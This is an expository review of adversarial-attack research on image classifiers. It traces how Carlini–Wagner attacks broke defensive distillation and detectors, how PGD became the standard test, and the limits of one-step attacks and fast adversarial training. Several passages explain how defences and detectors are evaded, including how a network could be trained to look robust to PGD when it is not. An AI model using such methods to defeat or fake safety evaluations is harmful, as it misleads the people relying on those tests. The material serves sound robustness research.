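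JSMA failed for a different reason in each of its two versions. Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner that they had attacked distilled networks with the version that uses the softmax output, which fails because of rounding. The version that uses logits avoids rounding but gives equal weight to a change in any logit. If changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 but also raises another class's logit from −100 to −85, the attack rejects the change, even though the other logit is still too low to affect the classification. Distillation makes the logits larger, so these irrelevant changes become larger too.

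### The two breaks

Carlini and Wagner's first attack on distilled networks kept most of JSMA. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, took gradients of the resulting probabilities, and chose the pixel with the largest value of α − β. They also searched single pixels instead of pairs, which reduced the attack's computation several hundredfold. On MNIST at T = 100, it succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warned that this comparison was not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

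So a greedy attack was enough to break the defence once someone worked out why its original version had failed. Carlini and Wagner urged designers to investigate the cause themselves whenever an attack fails, since it may be superficial.

Carlini and Wagner's second break of defensive distillation, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used the optimisation attacks that now carry their names. The penalty term in these attacks uses the logits directly, so the softmax can't remove the gradient. The attacks succeeded on 100% of images in the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no robustness, which fits most of their measurements. In the ℓ∞ norm on MNIST, for example, the average change to an image needed to reach a random target class rose only from 0.16 to 0.18. But in the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10 it rose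 from 0.33 to 0.60, so distillation did make that attack harder.

They also repeated the experiment at different temperatures. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, but the distance from the original inputs to the adversarial examples found by their own ℓ2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had therefore made JSMA fail without moving the adversarial examples further away.

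Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. They created adversarial examples on an ordinary network and ran them on the distilled one, since images that fool one model often fool another. When they required the ordinary network to favour the wrong class by a large enough margin (κ = 40), almost all of the examples also fooled the distilled network.

Rounding explains why L-BFGS failed against distillation, because changing the loss made L-BFGS work again. It can't be the whole reason FGSM failed, because distillation still stopped FGSM when Carlini and Wagner restored the division by T. They could not say why, and this remains unexplained.

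### Ten broken detectors

By 2017, many researchers had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. They first ran their ℓ2 attack on the classifier alone, simulating an attacker who didn't know about the detector, and then attacked the classifier and the detector together.

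One method was to merge the classifier and the detector into a single network with an extra class for "adversarial". The extra class's logit exceeded all the others exactly when the detector raised an alarm. An image that this network assigns to a wrong class other than "adversarial" therefore fools the classifier and evades the detector. The table gives the results for three detectors, with distances in the ℓ2 norm.

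| Detector | FGSM and JSMA images detected | Carlini–Wagner images detected, attacker unaware of detector | Attack aimed at the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, MNIST | Nearly 100% | 98.5% | Always succeeds; average distance rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Second network reading inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 81%, with 28% false alarms | Defeats the detector; distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
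| Disagreement between randomised runs, MNIST | 96% | 75% | Succeeds 98% of the time; distance rises from 2.05 to 3.68 |

A stronger attack was enough to show that the second detector fails, because a detector that rejects 28% of ordinary images is useless in practice. The same attack had little effect on the first detector, which had been trained on examples from it. That detector failed only when Carlini and Wagner designed an attack against it. The results support two recommendations, to use a strong iterative attack and to adapt it to the defence. Without the adapted attack, the first detector would have wrongly appeared sound.

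The third detector was the hardest to beat, and the only one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. It uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, runs the image many times and raises an alarm if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first combined attack failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the images. The detector measured disagreement using probabilities, so no value of c worked throughout the search, the same problem they had found with probability-based penalties in 2016. They replaced the merged network with a sum of logit penalties over several fixed versions of the randomised network, and the success rate rose to 98%. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times as large as without the detector, though people still couldn't see them.

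Some detectors had also relied on a peculiarity of the data. One looked for unusual patterns in an image's principal components, which describe it by the directions in which images vary most. On MNIST, the detector mostly responded to the border pixels, which are almost always zero in real digits but not in adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, where images have no blank border, this difference disappeared.

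Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to use strong iterative attacks instead of relying on FGSM or JSMA alone. They also asked researchers to design attacks for the specific defence, report false-alarm rates, test on more than MNIST, and publish their code. Most of the papers they examined had done none of this, and they could not get the code for seven of the ten detectors even after asking for it.

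Their tests with an unaware attacker later caused trouble, because other researchers cited them to justify assuming such an attacker. The two had included this weak attacker only to show that some defences failed even against it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues reported that the two regretted not making that purpose clearer in the detector paper.

### The public challenges

Mądry and colleagues published their work on PGD in June 2017, a month after the paper on detectors. They also invited the public to break their networks, which the developers of earlier defences had rarely done.

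In *MNIST challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) released the training code and the network's architecture but kept the weights secret. They also published a hash of the network file, a short code that changes if the file does, to show that they would not swap the network later. Entrants had to alter all 10,000 test images within ε = 0.3 and submit them. The matching *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) used ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale.

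In this first phase, entrants did not have the weights, so they usually attacked a similar network and hoped that the images would also fool the defended one. In the conference version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues counted about fifteen entries for MNIST, the best of which lowered accuracy to roughly 93%. No CIFAR-10 entry beat their own attack, which left accuracy at about 64%. These results were encouraging for the defence but provided little evidence about PGD as a white-box test.

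In the second, more informative phase, Mądry and colleagues released the MNIST weights in October 2017 and the CIFAR-10 weights in December, and ranked white-box attacks on both networks. The attacks in the first three rows all use cross-entropy.

| White-box attack | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.36% | 55.55% |
| PGD, one run | 92.52% (100 steps) | 47.04% (20 steps) |
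| PGD with restarts | 89.62% (50 restarts) | 45.21% (10 restarts) |
| Best attack | 88.00% (August 2021) | 44.71% (as of August 2018) |

On MNIST, almost four years of public competition lowered accuracy under attack by only 1.62 percentage points from the initial result for PGD with restarts. FGSM would have overstated robustness by at least 8.36 points, and PGD without restarts by at least 4.52. On CIFAR-10, where the available ranking covers less than a year, the best attack lowered accuracy by half a point more than PGD with ten restarts.

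These are good results for PGD, but both networks had trained against PGD. The results can't show how well the attack works on a different kind of defence, such as one that removes the gradient.

The challenges also made it easy for anyone developing a defence to run the same attack. The published code included a working PGD script and another that checked whether an attack stayed within the budget and measured its success. No one seems to have measured how much this contributed to PGD's spread.

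### Standard practice by 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) wrote in the introduction to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that testing against iterative attacks "has become standard practice in evaluating defenses". This is the clearest dated statement of the change, and it came less than two years after Papernot and McDaniel had used FGSM and JSMA to support a defence.

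The remark is an observation by three experienced attackers, who did not count how many papers used each attack. It covers iterative attacks in general, such as BIM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. For their own tests, Athalye and colleagues used PGD for ℓ∞ budgets and a Carlini–Wagner attack for ℓ2 budgets. They added that choosing between such optimisers matters far less than using one at all, a claim that needs its own evidence.

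Athalye and colleagues noticed that once developers expected to face iterative attacks, new defences appeared that seemed to withstand them. Most of the defences they examined did this by obstructing the gradient.

### The 2019 guidelines

In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues turned the practice into written advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Its nine authors included people who had been on opposite sides in 2016. Among them were Goodfellow, who had introduced FGSM; Kurakin, who had introduced BIM; Mądry and Dimitris Tsipras, who had introduced the PGD evaluation; and Papernot, who had led the work on both JSMA and defensive distillation.

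They named a different starting attack for each norm:

- for ℓ∞, the PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues;
- for ℓ2, the Carlini–Wagner attack;
- for ℓ1, a 2017 attack by Chen and colleagues.

Carlini and colleagues recommended PGD as the first choice for one norm, but insisted that the attacks they recommended were only starting points. They had developed these attacks on standard networks, and a defence that changes the architecture or the training may need different settings or a different attack. They advised evaluators to start from a random point, try several step sizes, and check that doubling the number of steps doesn't make the attack succeed on more images. They saw little use in running both BIM and PGD, because the two are so similar.

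They allowed FGSM as one part of an evaluation but never as the only attack. They thought JSMA and DeepFool could still be useful but needed more care to apply correctly than a gradient attack with many steps. Their warning about FGSM suggests that some researchers were still relying on it a year after Athalye and colleagues had called iterative testing standard.

They also worried that people would follow the advice mechanically. They warned that a completely ineffective defence could pass every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences, including the one by Mądry and colleagues, did not pass them all.

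### Carlini's explanation in hindsight

None of these papers explains why PGD became better known than the Carlini–Wagner attack, which came first and which many researchers already trusted. Carlini offers an explanation in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (2022).

He recalls that in 2016 the field was moving towards elaborate, hand-made attacks, and he is proudest of having argued for plain gradient descent. Hand-made attacks worked on undefended networks but were hard to adapt when a defence made them fail. Gradient descent was easier to work with because people already understood it from training networks. The papers of the time partly support his account. JSMA fits his description well, and it took some work to explain why it failed on distilled networks. But FGSM, BIM and Szegedy's L-BFGS attack were all gradient methods too, so the field was less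 committed to hand-made attacks than he suggests.

He also recalls that he and Wagner thought the attack so simple that they first planned to send the paper to a workshop. They then submitted it to a European security conference, which rejected it. Reviewers complained that it had "no real insights". By 2022 it was, by his count, the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference.

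Carlini now thinks the attack he developed with Wagner was too complicated. He had tuned every part of it, and remembers each refinement improving the results by something like 5%. Mądry and colleagues left the refinements out, and he considers their version better because it is simpler. The measurements from 2016 support him, and one refinement even did slightly worse than a simpler alternative. With the best penalty and a random target, the tanh substitution that keeps pixel values valid gave an average ℓ2 distance of 3.47 on MNIST, while clipping the values after each step, which Carlini and Wagner called projected gradient descent, gave 3.41. The complete attack did find smaller changes than repeated sign steps in the ℓ∞ norm, averaging 0.16 against 0.19 on MNIST and 0.013 against 0.014 on CIFAR-10. But both methods succeeded on every image, and the sign steps were about ten times faster.

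His other reason is that PGD had a name. He and Wagner never named their attack, because it seemed wrong to invent a label for ordinary gradient descent. Their colleagues at Berkeley called it the "optimization attack", and the draft still contains a note to find a better title for the section that presents it. Carlini believes that PGD deserved to win on technical grounds alone and that the name merely helped. That is plausible, but the simpler attack and the better name arrived in the same paper, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much each contributed.

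## The theoretical case for PGD

Mądry and colleagues did more than show that PGD worked on particular networks. They also gave a reason to think that one attack could stand in for many others:

1. By definition, a model is robust on an image if its loss stays small under every change within the budget.
2. Attacking the model means searching for the permitted change with the highest loss, and adversarial training means adjusting the weights to lower that loss. One good search method therefore serves both purposes.
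3. In experiments, PGD runs from different random points end at different local maxima, but with almost the same loss.
4. This suggests a conjecture, that no attack using only gradients will find much better maxima than PGD.
5. Nearly everyone who optimises large neural networks uses gradient methods, so attackers will probably use them too.
6. A model that withstands PGD should therefore withstand every attack in current use.

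The conclusion depends on the conjecture, and the conjecture rests on measurements from a few networks that classify small images.

### One formula for attack and training

The min-max formulation puts the attacker's problem inside the developer's:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximisation, over the change δ, is the attack. The outer minimisation, over the weights θ, is adversarial training, in which the developer seeks the lowest average worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this type to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

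Suppose a developer must choose between two sets of weights, and an attacker can make only two changes to the image:

| | Loss, no change | Loss, change A | Loss, change B | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Second weights | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training selects the first weights, but the min-max formula selects the second. If the developer's attack finds change A but misses change B, the worst losses appear to be 0.3 for the first weights and 0.6 for the second. The developer then picks the wrong weights, and an evaluator who uses the same attack confirms the choice. Any real attack can cause this error, because it can underestimate the inner maximum but never overestimate it, and the guarantee in step 1 requires the true maximum.

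An attack used for training must also take little computation. Seven PGD steps add seven gradient computations to a training update that otherwise needs one. The thousands of computations in a full Carlini–Wagner search would make training impractical. Mądry and colleagues didn't use restarts during training, since each image gets a new random start each time it comes up.

Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to justify taking an ordinary training step on the image that PGD returns. If the loss is smooth in the weights and one change δ* to the image raises it more than any other, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at δ*. They acknowledge that neural networks break these conditions, because ReLUs have a kink and PGD finds only local maxima. They expect training never to land exactly on a kink, and they apply the theorem to a smaller region where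 PGD's local maximum is the highest point. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply, though the method seems to work in practice.

Ties between maxima cause a more serious problem. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Latorre and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a training step based on one adversarial example can make the model less robust to others. For example, a model might have one weight w and face two possible changes to its input, with losses 1 + w and 1 − w. At w = 0 both losses are 1. If the attack finds the first change, training might lower w to −0.1. This reduces the first loss to 0.9 but raises the second to 1.1, so the worst-case loss increases. Such near-ties are likely if PGD's many maxima have almost the same loss, so the clustering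 that supports PGD as a test weakens this justification for using it in training.

Adversarial training can still work without that justification. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used the Reluplex verifier to find the smallest ℓ∞ change that would make a network with only 72 hidden units classify a digit as a chosen wrong class. In the 35 cases that the verifier finished both with and without adversarial training, the training raised the average smallest change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these minimums are proven, no future attack can succeed with a smaller change in those cases.

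### What the maxima look like

To see how the loss varies within the budget, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 20 times on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, starting each run from a new random point. They tested both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The loss rose fairly steadily and levelled off after a small number of steps. The final values were close together, especially on CIFAR-10.

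They then took five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random points per image until the loss levelled off. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

The runs might have reached similar losses because they all ended at the same point, so Mądry and colleagues also measured the distances and angles between the maxima. The distances were about the same as between two random points in the budget. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, that is an ℓ2 distance of about 1.42, if no pixel value is close to 0 or 255. The angles were close to 90 degrees, as expected for unrelated directions, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular.

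The loss dipped in the middle of a straight line between two maxima but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some adversarial changes pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. An attack such as FGSM, which computes only that gradient, would never find them.

### Why clustering would make the optimiser unimportant

Suppose all the maxima for an image have losses between 4.8 and 5.0. Two optimisers may reach different maxima, but their losses will differ by at most 0.2. A better update rule would save time without changing the result much. FGSM doesn't benefit from this clustering because it stops after one step, whether or not it has reached a maximum. This would explain why Athalye, Carlini and Wagner thought iterating mattered far more than the choice of optimiser.

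The explanation holds only if each optimiser runs until the loss levels off, and a slow one may not reach that point in a fixed number of steps. The other optimisers must also end at maxima similar to PGD's, but the measurements cover only the maxima that PGD reached.

Similar losses also do not guarantee similar answers. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss below 0.69 means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the answer is right. A loss above 2.30 means that it has less than a tenth, so another class has a higher probability and the answer is wrong. Between those values, the answer can be right or wrong. At a loss of 1.2, for example, the correct class has a probability of about 0.30, which is the highest if the other nine classes share the rest equally, but not if one of them has 0.40.

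Clustering therefore makes a single PGD run a reliable test for images whose loss maxima all lie clearly on one side of the boundary between correct and incorrect classification, but not for borderline images. Mądry and colleagues' results suggest that there are quite a few borderline images. With 40 steps, their adversarially trained MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy against one PGD run and 90.4% against 20 restarts, so about 280 of the 10,000 test images withstood a single run but not all 20. With 100 steps, restarts lowered accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%.

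### The conjecture and the comparison with cryptography

Mądry and colleagues called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. A first-order attack uses the loss and its gradient, but not its curvature. In an earlier version of the paper, they also called PGD their "optimal" first-order adversary, but they changed "optimal" to "reliable" in a later version.

As further evidence, Madry et al. reported that networks trained against PGD also withstood other attacks. On MNIST, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts reduced accuracy to 89.3%, the lowest of any attack. FGSM reduced it to 95.6%, and adversarial images made on other networks left it at 95.4% or higher. But apart from FGSM, the white-box attacks were all PGD, some with a different loss or a chosen target class, so the comparison did little to test whether an independent method could find better maxima.

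Mądry and colleagues compared their limit on the attacker with one from cryptography. Cryptographers usually require only that a cipher withstand every attacker whose computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the key. Mądry's group limited the attacker's information instead of computing time, because the computational complexity of many machine-learning problems is poorly understood, while gradient methods dominate in practice.

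The comparison with cryptography helps to state what a defence promises, but the two limits cover different sets of attacks. A bound on computing time covers every method that is fast enough, including those nobody has invented, while a bound on information leaves out some methods that attackers already have, such as exact solvers and searches that use only the model's outputs. The main weakness of the bound on information is that a real attacker has no reason to respect it. The lack of a proof matters less, since cryptographers also rely on unproved assumptions.

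Mądry and colleagues expected their guarantee to be even stronger against attackers who can't see the gradient. An ideal attacker with gradients is at least as powerful as one without, since it can ignore them when they don't help, but PGD always relies on them. If the gradient is misleading, a gradient-free attack may succeed where PGD fails, as happened with the group's own MNIST network in the ℓ2 norm.

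### Maxima that random starts miss

Mądry and colleagues conceded that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist, but thought gradient methods would struggle to find them. If PGD reaches such a maximum from at least 0.003% of the starting points in the perturbation budget, 100,000 random starts have about a 95% chance of finding it. However, a box half as wide as the budget in all 3,072 dimensions fills only about 10⁻⁹²⁵ of its volume, so random starts find such a box only if gradients lead there from a much larger region.

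Five images per dataset is also a small sample. Even if Mądry and colleagues chose them at random, finding no outlier among five is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with outliers in up to 45% of all images.

Exact solvers show how much PGD can miss. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact worst-case error of several MNIST networks and compared it with the error PGD found. Most of the networks were trained with certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst loss. The last column below is calculated from their figures and counts only images the network classified correctly before any change.

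| Training | ε (ℓ∞) | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD found nearly all the vulnerable images at the smallest budget, but missed over two-fifths of them at the largest. It failed most often when the nearest adversarial example lay just inside the budget. Tjeng and colleagues explain that such an image probably has few adversarial examples, so PGD reaches one from fewer starting points. They add that a developer could exploit this by training a network to have its adversarial examples just inside the budget. The network would then appear robust to PGD when it was not.

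More steps and restarts don't necessarily remove the gap. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reports PGD results with 200 steps and ten restarts. For an MNIST network with certified training, PGD found an error of 2.11% at ε = 0.1, and a solver proved that the true error was at most 2.23%. For another such network at ε = 0.3, PGD found an error of 6.12%, and the proven upper bound was 8.05%.

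These results don't refute the conjecture, because an exact solver isn't a gradient attack, and better gradient attacks might have missed the same images. But the results show that a model can withstand PGD and still misclassify a perturbed image within the budget.

Carlini and colleagues interpret their exact results as support for the conjecture. The verifier finished 38 of 90 cases for the ordinary network. In those cases, the Carlini–Wagner attack's ℓ∞ changes averaged 0.042, and the true minimum averaged 0.038. In many individual cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's change. If the attack needs a change of 0.30 and the true minimum is 0.20, an evaluator using the attack with any budget between the two would wrongly count the image as robust.

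When the attack fell short, gradient descent had often moved away from the best solution at the start and ended in a worse local minimum. Starting from random points did not help much. A small initial step towards the known solution was enough for gradient descent to reach it, but an attacker doesn't know that direction in advance. A good solution can therefore be reachable by gradient descent but hard to find with random restarts. The evidence comes from a tiny network and ten source images, so it can't show how common this is in larger models.

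### When the gradient is no guide

All of this assumes that the gradient points in a direction that increases the loss. On a defensively distilled network, the gradient can be exactly zero, so PGD stays at its starting point. Every run then ends with a loss close to zero, and the final losses are tightly clustered even though the attack has not found a maximum. An evaluator who sees only that many runs end with similarly low losses can't tell whether the model is robust or the attack has failed.

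Ordinary networks can have the same problem in a milder form. Lee and Chandrakasan found that PGD left 7.94% accuracy on a network trained on TinyImageNet, a set of downsized photographs. They then attacked the images that were still classified correctly, using the second most likely class as the target, which avoids losses close to zero. Accuracy fell to 4.10%, even though PGD alone had been given as many random starts as the two attacks combined.

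The second attack also used only gradients, so on a broad reading it contradicts the conjecture. The conjecture could also be read more narrowly, as a claim about the maxima of one fixed loss that assumes exact gradients, whereas this attack changed the loss to avoid rounding errors. The narrower claim may still hold, but under it, robustness to PGD on one loss does not imply robustness to every gradient attack.

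Even an accurate gradient describes only the network's behaviour near one point. In another of Lee and Chandrakasan's networks, an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLUs on or off and changed 20.60% of the choices made by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a group. PGD's small steps reduce this problem, but they can't reveal a better maximum in a distant part of the budget.

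### Later theory and measurements

No one has yet proved in general that PGD finds good maxima for deep networks. Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved a more limited result in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, for a network with one hidden layer, random weights, a quadratic loss and an ℓ2 budget. If the layer is wide enough and the budget and step size are small enough, PGD very probably gets close to a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps.

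The proof has two parts. Inside the budget, the gradient never vanishes, so every step makes progress until the attack reaches the edge. The edge has no saddle points, where the loss is level but still rises in some direction, so the attack doesn't get stuck before it nears a maximum.

Deng and colleagues also found that the maxima lie closer together when the inputs and the budget are scaled down together. They offer this as a partial explanation for the similar losses that Mądry and colleagues observed. But their theorem describes a network before training, and the required width grows as the input dimension to the power 2.5. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is about 17 million hidden units, up to an unknown constant factor. The proof also uses the gradient itself, whereas the usual ℓ∞ attack uses only its sign. The theorem therefore helps explain PGD's success but doesn't establish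 it for the networks that people test.

Other theoretical work assumes that the attack already succeeds. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that adversarial training converges if the attack finds an approximate maximum and the loss is sufficiently smooth. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) proves a guarantee for very wide networks, but only against the attack used in training. A network trained against PGD will resist PGD but may not resist other attacks.

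*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) studies how the loss changes with the weights rather than the input. It approximates the worst-case loss using PGD, which it describes as "believed to be" the strongest first-order attack. Its measurements depend on this conjecture, so they can't test it.

The more recent *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) confirms that the loss levels off quickly. Durgule recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, with one run per network on each of 3,000 correctly classified images. The average loss levelled off before the last step, but this revealed little about robustness. Adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves even when their robust accuracies differed substantially. The step at which the model first gave a wrong answer distinguished these networks better.

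Durgule's experiment doesn't test whether different starts reach similar losses, because it recorded only one run per image. None of these later studies repeats the measurement with 100,000 starts on a larger trained network, so the direct evidence for clustering at that scale still comes from the original ten images.

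## Experiments that compare one step with many

The most direct way to measure the effect of iteration is to run FGSM and an iterative attack on the same network, with the same images and perturbation budget. The difference depends heavily on how the network was trained.

### An ordinary ImageNet network

Kurakin and colleagues made this comparison in the paper that introduced BIM. They attacked Inception v3, a large image classifier, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with budgets ε from 2 to 128 levels out of 255. Even at the smallest budgets, FGSM halved top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is correct. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to ε = 32 and came close to zero only at ε = 128, where FGSM adds so much noise that people can't recognise the images either.

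BIM did better than FGSM when the perturbation budget ε was below 48, and its finer changes left the images recognisable. Raising ε above 48 did not improve BIM's results. The version of BIM that targets the least likely class made the network misclassify most images even when ε was small.

FGSM gains little from a larger budget because it always uses the whole budget. At ε = 16 it moves almost every pixel value by 16 levels, even if a change of 4 would have fooled the network. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), a single step towards the least likely class left an ordinary Inception v3 with 27.2% accuracy at ε = 8 and 29.5% at ε = 16. Worst-case accuracy cannot rise when the attacker has a larger budget, so the increase comes from a weakness in the attack.

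The benefit of iterating also depended on the attacker's goal. At ε = 16, repeating the step towards the least likely class lowered accuracy from 29.5% to 0.7%. Attacks that only moved away from the correct class gained much less. FGSM left accuracy at 31% to 37% for ε from 2 to 32, and BIM still left 25.9% at ε = 16. The reason may be near-zero losses, a problem Lee and Chandrakasan later avoided by aiming for a wrong class.

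### Networks trained to resist one step

Kurakin and colleagues also trained an Inception v3 on batches in which one-step adversarial examples replaced half of the images. Mądry and colleagues trained separate versions of a CIFAR-10 network, with layers ten times the usual width, on ordinary images, FGSM examples and PGD examples. In the table, the ImageNet attacks target the least likely class at ε = 16, and the CIFAR-10 attacks are FGSM and PGD at ε = 8.

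| Dataset | Training images | Accuracy, one step | Accuracy, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 29.5% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet | Half one-step examples | 73.9% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM examples | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD examples | 56.1% | 45.8% |

On ImageNet, the training appears to have raised robust accuracy by 44 percentage points when measured with a one-step test, but by 0.8 points with an iterative one. On CIFAR-10, an evaluator using only FGSM would have ranked the FGSM-trained network first by 39 points, although PGD fools it on every image.

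The one-step attacks also overstated the robust accuracy of the ordinary networks by about 29 points, but no one had proposed those networks as defences. For the PGD-trained network, accuracy under the two attacks differs by only 10 points, and it is much more robust than the ordinary one under both. Iteration therefore matters most when a network has learned to resist a single step, but it does not defeat every defence that stops FGSM, as defensive distillation showed.

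Mądry and colleagues note that when the perturbation budget ε is small, the loss is often so close to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train against.

Kurakin and colleagues had also tried training on iterative examples, but found no benefit and suspected that the method needed much larger models. Mądry and colleagues succeeded on smaller images a year later.

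### Label leaking

The attack raised the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy, from 90.3% on unaltered images to 95.1% on FGSM images. Kurakin and colleagues had already seen this effect on ImageNet, where their FGSM-trained network classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly, but between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on ε.

They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and the resulting change is so simple and regular that a network can learn to recognise it and infer the label. They counted a label as leaked if the network correctly classified the adversarial image made with that label but misclassified the corresponding adversarial image made without it.

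Label leaking disappeared when training and testing both used the least likely class as the target, which doesn't require the correct label. It also disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because their changes are more varied. Goodfellow's original FGSM-trained network for handwritten digits had leaked labels too, but on only 79 out of 10,000 examples at ε = 0.3, and nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than that.

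Kurakin and colleagues advised evaluators to replace FGSM with one-step attacks that don't use the correct label. Doing so removes the label leak but doesn't make a one-step test reliable. The 73.9% accuracy in the table comes from such an attack, and iterating that attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes the explanation, because its experiments produced the same effect without using correct labels. It compares the gradient at the original image with the gradient at the FGSM image and finds a slightly negative correlation for some budgets. When the gradients are negatively correlated, a direction that raises the loss at the start of the step can lower it by the end, as in the two-variable example, where FGSM moved to (1, 1) and reduced the loss. The two explanations are compatible, since a network could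 learn to curve its loss in this way.

### Catastrophic overfitting

After these results, many researchers considered FGSM training useless. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that it can work if each step starts from a random point within the perturbation budget. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them using 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, PGD |
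|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The one-step networks took about 12 minutes to train, compared with 69 for the PGD-trained one. Wong and colleagues also trained small networks on handwritten digits and verified them with an exact solver to check that the robustness was real. At ε = 0.1, the solver proved 96.8% of test images safe for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. One step can therefore be enough to train a robust network, though testing it takes more.

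The two networks that scored 0.00% failed partway through training. In such runs the network becomes fairly robust, then loses all its accuracy under PGD within a couple of epochs (passes through the training images). Its accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, rises at the same time, so a developer who watches only that attack sees an improvement. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting and found that they could detect it by running five steps of PGD on one batch at the end of each epoch. Stopping training at that point preserved 38.86% accuracy under PGD for the network that trained without a random start.

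Random starts make the collapse less likely but don't rule it out. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports occasional collapses with the recommended settings, and argues that successful runs succeed because they recover. Switching to PGD for a few batches after a collapse served the same purpose as a random start. The problem also occurs with attacks other than FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) finds it with a one-step version of DeepFool. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l₀ Bounded Perturbations* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) finds it in the ℓ0 norm, where a single step changes poorly chosen pixels and the existing remedies don't properly solve the problem.

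### What the recent measurements add

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches during training with a single-step attack. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD dropped from 0.82 to 0.00, so the two attacks no longer changed images in similar directions.

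Training does little to reverse this collapse. Pan moved the network's weights in a straight line from their running average, which had stayed robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the way, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness.

Pan also found that a short iterative attack can miss the collapse. A network that ten-step PGD defeated still had 86% accuracy against PGD with three steps of 2/255. These steps can change a value by at most 6/255 in total, which is less than the budget of 8/255.

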